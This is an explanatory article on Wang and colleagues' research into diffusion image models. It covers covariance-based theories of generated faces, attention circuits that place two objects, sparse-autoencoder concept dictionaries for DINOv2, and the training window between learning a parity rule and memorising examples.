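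For a more direct test, Wang and colleagues made the statistics differ by sorting the faces along one principal component and training separate models on the bottom, middle and top of the range. These models' images were much less alike than those of models trained on random samples. Sorting also changes which kinds of face are in each set, so the experiment can't completely isolate the effect of the mean and covariance. In another experiment, they trained U-Nets for five times as long as usual. The images first moved towards the formula's prediction, then later drifted away from it as the two models' images became less alike.

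They also edited the starting noise of a trained U-Net. Weakening the noise along the 50 directions of highest variance left a clean face on a plain grey background. Changing it along the 200 directions of lowest variance made almost no visible difference. Both results fit the formula, in which the covariance determines how much each part of the noise affects the image.

### The effect of a small training set

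With fewer photographs, the estimated covariance is less accurate, and the resulting errors in the denoiser do not cancel out on average. As a simplified example, suppose the true variance along some direction is 0.04 and σ is 0.1, so the best denoiser keeps 80% of the deviation. If one small dataset gives a variance estimate of 0.01 and another gives 0.07, the estimates average to the true value, but the two denoisers keep 50% and 87.5%, an average of only about 69%. A denoiser with the true variance would keep 69% if the noise variance were about 0.018 instead of 0.01.

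Wang and colleagues proved a general version of this with random matrix theory, the mathematics of large tables of random numbers. On average, a linear denoiser trained on *n* images acts like one with the true covariance and a larger noise variance, κ, which satisfies

κ = σ² + (κ/*n*) ∑ₖ λₖ/(λₖ + κ)

The sum runs over all directions and roughly counts those that stand out above the noise. The extra noise grows with the number of these directions per training image. Low-variance directions lose the most, so the generated pictures move towards the mean. A model trained on too few faces should therefore produce faces too close to the average, with overly smooth skin and plain backgrounds.

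The same mathematics gives the size of the remaining differences between two denoisers trained on separate samples. It is a product of three factors:

- **Direction.** The difference is largest along directions whose variance is close to κ. Far above κ, both denoisers keep nearly everything, and far below it they keep nearly nothing. For faces, the two therefore differ in broad shading at high noise and in small highlights at low noise.
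- **Input.** The difference is larger for noisy images that lie far from the mean along high-variance directions.
- **Dataset size.** With plenty of data, doubling the number of images halves the average squared difference.

To test these predictions, they trained U-Nets on several collections of photographs, and DiTs on some of them, using between 300 and 30,000 images. With 1,000 images or fewer, the networks mostly reproduced training images. A linear denoiser cannot do this, so the theory doesn't apply at those sizes. From about 3,000 images, the networks produced new faces that were smoother and more average than real ones, as predicted. These differences had disappeared by about 30,000 images. The DiTs were more consistent than the U-Nets at every training set size, which the theory can't explain because it ignores the network's design.

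The theory also predicts which starting noise will lead to the largest differences, using only the covariance and the number of images. For U-Nets trained on 30,000 faces, the correlation between predicted and measured differences was 0.33 across 1,000 noise patterns. It was 0.94 in a comparable test on single denoising steps with linear denoisers. The U-Nets also differed much more than predicted, so small errors in the covariance cannot explain most of the difference.

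## Experiments on circuits, concepts and rule learning in trained networks

The mean and covariance of a set of photographs can explain the rough layout of a generated picture, but not how a network turns the word "above" into an image of one object over another. To study questions like this, Wang trained small networks on artificial tasks with known correct answers, and worked with Thomas Fel to catalogue the visual features inside a large vision model.

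### How a diffusion transformer places two objects

Image generators often get the arrangement wrong when a prompt names two objects. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Wang, Fan and Pan studied this problem in networks small enough to analyse in detail. The three contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR. They trained diffusion transformers (DiTs) from scratch on 10,000 simple pictures of two shapes on a grey background, with captions such as "red square is above blue circle". The dataset used three shapes, two colours and eight spatial relations: left, right, above, below and the four diagonals.

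A text encoder converts each word of the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The picture enters the transformer as 64 tokens, one for each patch of an 8-by-8 grid, and each token includes a signal marking its position. The prompt affects the picture only through cross-attention heads, which pass information from the words to the patches.

In one version, each word had a fixed random embedding plus a signal for its position in the sentence. Without the position signal, the model could not distinguish "red square above blue circle" from "blue circle above red square", which contain the same words, and it got the relation right in only 21% of pictures.

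Wang and her co-authors averaged more than 10 million attention maps by type of word and type of patch to find the heads that mattered. With random embeddings and word positions, a picture of a red square above a blue circle depends mainly on two heads. The first, head 8 in layer 2 (L2H8), compares the word "above" with each patch's place on the grid, and the match is strongest at the top and fades towards the bottom. The head adds a corresponding tag to the patches, marking the upper part of the picture as the place for the first object. This happens from the first denoising step, while the picture is still pure noise.

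The other is head 3 in layer 4 (L4H3), which is most active between steps 4 and 8 of 14. It passes information from the word "square" to the patches that carry the tag, where a square forms. It also connects the word "circle" to the patches where the circle appears.

Ablation supports this account. When the researchers cut the link between L2H8 and the relation words, relation accuracy fell from 67% to 33%, close to what random placement would achieve, because any picture with the square clearly higher than the circle counts as "above". Cutting the link between L4H3 and the shape words lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%, so the model must have other ways to get most shapes right. The same cuts in other heads had little effect. The best evidence that the two heads work in sequence comes from a further test, in which the researchers fed the output of L2H8 directly into L4H3 and the tagged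 patches began to attend to the word "square".

The 67% starting point in the ablation test is well below the "near-perfect accuracy" that the paper reports, partly because of the scoring. A picture counts as correct on the relation only if a program first finds both objects in the right shapes and colours. In the main evaluation, the same type of model passed that check in 85.5% of pictures and got the relation right in 84.3%, so it almost always arranged the objects correctly when both were there. Wang and colleagues do not explain why the starting point in the ablation test was lower than 84%.

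### The same task with a pretrained text encoder

Most image generators use a text encoder pretrained on large amounts of language. T5, the encoder used in these experiments, processes the whole sentence before it produces an embedding for any word, so its embedding of "circle" also contains information about the square and the word "above".

The T5-based model used this. Hiding the relation word from its cross-attention heads made little difference, while hiding the last shape word, "circle", reduced shape and relation accuracy by about 50%. The researchers could also change the arrangement by editing only the embedding of "circle". They estimated which part of it represented each relation, subtracted the part for "lower left" and added the part for "lower right" at double strength. The objects moved accordingly and mostly kept their shapes and colours.

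The encoders differed in how they handled a small change in wording. The training captions never had "the" before the second object, so the researchers added it, as in "red square is above the blue circle".

| Text encoder | Relation accuracy with the usual wording | With "the" added |
|---|---|---|
| Random embeddings | 84% | 86% |
| T5 | 81% | 50% |
| CLIP | 76% | 78% |

The T5-based model still drew the right objects but put them in the wrong places. On average across all prompts, the first object was 34 pixels too far to the left of the second, in a 128-pixel-wide picture. The extra word changes T5's embedding of "circle", and part of that change lies along the directions that represent spatial relations.

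Wang and colleagues conclude that a model is easier to disrupt when it reads the relation from an object's embedding. Their results with CLIP, an encoder trained to match captions with images, are evidence against this as a general rule. A CLIP-based model also relied on the last shape word and hardly on the relation word, but the extra "the" did not disrupt it, so the weakness may be specific to T5.

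T5 does not always lead to this strategy, either. Li and Wang's *A Two-Stage Cross-Attention Circuit for Spatial-Relation Binding in Small Diffusion Transformers* found a two-stage circuit in another small T5-based model. Two early heads turned the relation word into a directional pattern across the grid, and switching off one of them cut spatial accuracy from 84% to 35%. Wang's *Poster at NEMI 2025 Workshop on Circuit underlying relational object generation* (2025) reported that models learned relations far more reliably from random embeddings with word positions than from T5. But in the later paper the two were about equal, apart from one T5-based model that almost never drew the right objects.

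It is unclear which circuit, if either, full-size generators use. The CVPR paper includes a short test of PixArt-Sigma, a generator trained on ordinary images. Accuracy was better than trivial for only 8 of 30 object pairs. For the prompt "A dog is on the left of a human", the position information came mostly from the relation word, with some from the nouns.

### Building a dictionary of visual concepts

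In the two-object task, the researchers knew in advance which features to look for. Nobody knows this for a network trained on ordinary photographs, and inspecting its units one by one doesn't reveal it, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder builds a list of features from the network's activity.

For each token, the vision network produces a list of numbers, *a*. The autoencoder converts *a* into a much longer list, *z*, with one strength for each dictionary entry, and sets all but a few of the strengths to zero. It then multiplies each remaining entry by its strength and adds the results to get *zD*, where *D* is the dictionary. Training adjusts the dictionary and the conversion together to minimize the squared difference between *a* and *zD* over many images. Because only a few entries can be active at once, training favors entries that capture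 recurring patterns. People then interpret an entry by looking at the pictures that activate it.

Two training runs of an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the same data can produce noticeably different dictionaries, which makes it hard to believe that either one lists the network's real features. Archetypal SAE, a method that Fel, Wang and others presented at ICML 2025, requires every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of activity that real images produced, with non-negative weights that add up to one. An ordinary autoencoder can put an entry far from any real activity if that reduces the error. The constraint makes dictionaries much more consistent across runs, although a consistent dictionary could still divide up the features differently from the network.

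### What the dictionary found in DINOv2

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained on unlabeled photographs. Fel is the first author, and the paper lists Wang as an equal contributor. Their dictionary of 32,000 concepts, with about eight active for each token, accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the model's activity across 1.4 million images.

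Engineers often adapt DINOv2 to a task by training a linear readout on top of it. To see which concepts each task depended on, the researchers combined each concept's average activity with its weight in the readout. Different tasks depended on largely different concepts.

Classification, which means naming the main object, drew on the widest range of concepts. For many classes, the most important concepts included a type that the paper calls "Elsewhere". In a picture of a rabbit, such a concept is active almost everywhere except on the rabbit, and it disappears if the researchers mask the rabbit out. A heat map of this concept would light up the grass, which could easily lead someone to conclude that the model recognises rabbits by their background.

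For segmentation, which means dividing a picture into its objects, the top 50 concepts all followed outlines. Depth estimation relied on three main groups of concepts, though DINOv2 had never trained on depth measurements. One group responded to perspective lines, another to shadows and the third to sudden changes in fine texture. The researchers separated the groups by editing pictures to remove one kind of cue at a time.

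DINOv2 also has four register tokens, which don't correspond to any patch of the picture. Hundreds of concepts were active only on these tokens, and they concerned properties of the whole picture, such as lighting or motion blur.

### Concepts as regions instead of directions

Sparse autoencoders assume the linear representation hypothesis, which treats each concept as a direction in the space of possible activity. Each direction is nearly perpendicular to most others, and only a few are in use at a time. The DINOv2 dictionary only partly fitted this hypothesis. Its entries overlapped more than randomly chosen directions would, and some pairs pointed in opposite directions, such as white shirts and black shirts. Three concepts were active across the whole dataset and indicated a patch's position. The representations of a single image's patches also formed a smooth, connected set, even after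 the researchers removed position information.

Fel and colleagues propose that a token's activity is a sum of several mixtures. A patch of fur might be mostly "rabbit" in a mixture of animals, mostly "brown" in a mixture of colours and mostly "fluffy" in a mixture of textures. Each mixture is a weighted average of a few reference points, called archetypes, so it lies within the convex region that those points enclose. This would matter to anyone who tries to strengthen a concept by editing a network's activity. Moving the activity towards an archetype gives the edit a natural endpoint, whereas moving it far enough along a direction produces activity unlike anything a real image causes.

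The theoretical case is based on how attention works. An attention head outputs a weighted average of the vectors it receives, with positive weights that add up to one, so its output lies in a convex region. The layer then adds the outputs of its heads, and the total lies in another convex region, called the Minkowski sum of the heads' regions. The proof is sound for attention, but it doesn't cover what the components between attention layers do to these regions.

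One piece of evidence is that a description based on archetypes reconstructed an image's tokens as well as the sparse autoencoder did, with only 10 archetypes per image. Another is that straight lines between tokens quickly left the range of real activity, while paths that moved from neighbour to neighbour stayed close to it. This second result is unexpected under a theory of convex regions, because a straight line between two points in such a region should stay inside it. The theory can allow for the result, since different tokens may use different sets of mixtures, but so could many other theories. Fel and colleagues describe the evidence as compatible with their hypothesis, not as proof of it.

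### When a network learns a rule and when it starts to copy

In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) followed networks during training to see when they learned a rule and when they began to memorise examples. Wang was first and corresponding author. The project grew partly out of her earlier work with Haim Sompolinsky on abstract rules, in which diffusion models had particular trouble with rules that combine several attributes.

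The main task uses pictures of 36 black or white pixels, divided into groups of *G* pixels. A picture is valid if every group has an even number of black pixels (even parity). In a group of three, either all the pixels are white or exactly two are black. Changing any one pixel breaks the rule, so a network has to use every pixel in the group. In groups of three or more, each pair of pixels matches exactly half the time, as it would in random pictures. The covariance therefore gives no information about the rule, and the linear denoisers in Wang's theory could not learn it.

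The researchers measured two points in training. The rule time is the first training step at which more than 90% of generated pictures are valid, and the copying time is the first at which more than 10% exactly match a training picture. They call the interval between the two the innovation window, when most of the generated pictures are both valid and new.

With 4,096 training pictures, a DiT took about 1,000 steps to learn the rule for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. It learned groups of six only some of the time, and groups of nine or more not at all within a million steps. The copying time hardly depended on the rule. It depended on the number of training pictures, *N*, and for one size of DiT the researchers fitted it with

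copying time ≈ 35 *N*^1.14 steps

For *N* = 4,096, *N*^1.14 is about 13,100, which gives about 460,000 steps. Each step uses 256 pictures, so by then the network has trained on every picture nearly 29,000 times. Doubling the number of pictures multiplies the copying time by about 2.2.

A harder rule shortens the window between learning the rule and starting to copy, and can eliminate it, because the network learns the rule later but starts to copy at the same time. For groups of three, the window lasts about 450,000 steps. For large groups, the network starts to copy before it has learned the rule, and from then on most of its valid pictures are copies. More data reopens the window by delaying the copying. The network never learned groups of six with 1,024 or 2,048 training pictures, for which the formula gives copying times of about 95,000 and 210,000 steps, but it could learn them with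 larger training sets. A larger network has a limited benefit because it learns the rule sooner but also starts to copy sooner.

Wang and her co-authors also examined which finished picture the denoiser moves each noisy picture towards. Early in training, every pattern of black and white pixels, valid or not, attracts the noisy pictures near it. Around the rule time, the valid patterns suddenly begin to attract noisy pictures from further away, so the invalid ones attract fewer. Much later, the training pictures gradually do the same, so valid patterns that the network has never seen attract fewer.

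Wang and colleagues also found separate times for learning the rule and copying training pictures in GPT-style transformers, which produce a picture one pixel at a time. The transformers learned the rule faster but also began copying much sooner, after about 6,700 steps for 4,096 pictures according to a fitted formula. The kind of rule also affected learning speed. Networks learned to produce pictures with a fixed number of positive pixels about as quickly as they learned parity in groups of two, even though the fixed-number rule covers all 36 pixels. Counting positive pixels takes only a simple sum, while parity depends jointly on every pixel in the group.

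### Recombination and creativity

The new pictures were mostly new combinations of old parts, which the researchers call "combinatorial creativity". For groups of up to 12 pixels, most of the valid groups that the DiTs generated had already appeared in the training set. This was hard to avoid, because there are only 2,048 valid groups of 12 pixels and 4,096 training pictures contain 12,288 groups, so nearly every valid group would have been in the training set. Many larger valid groups were missing from the training set, but the networks had failed to learn the rule at those sizes, and chance largely explains the new valid groups they did produce.

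The experiment is a clear example of how far recombination can go. Each group of three pixels has only four valid patterns, but a picture has twelve groups, which allows about 16.8 million valid pictures. The network trained on 4,096 of them. Recombination works here because any valid group can go beside any other. When a single parity rule covers all 36 pixels, a network can't build a valid picture by choosing each part separately. The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether human creativity is also recombination, a question Wang raises.
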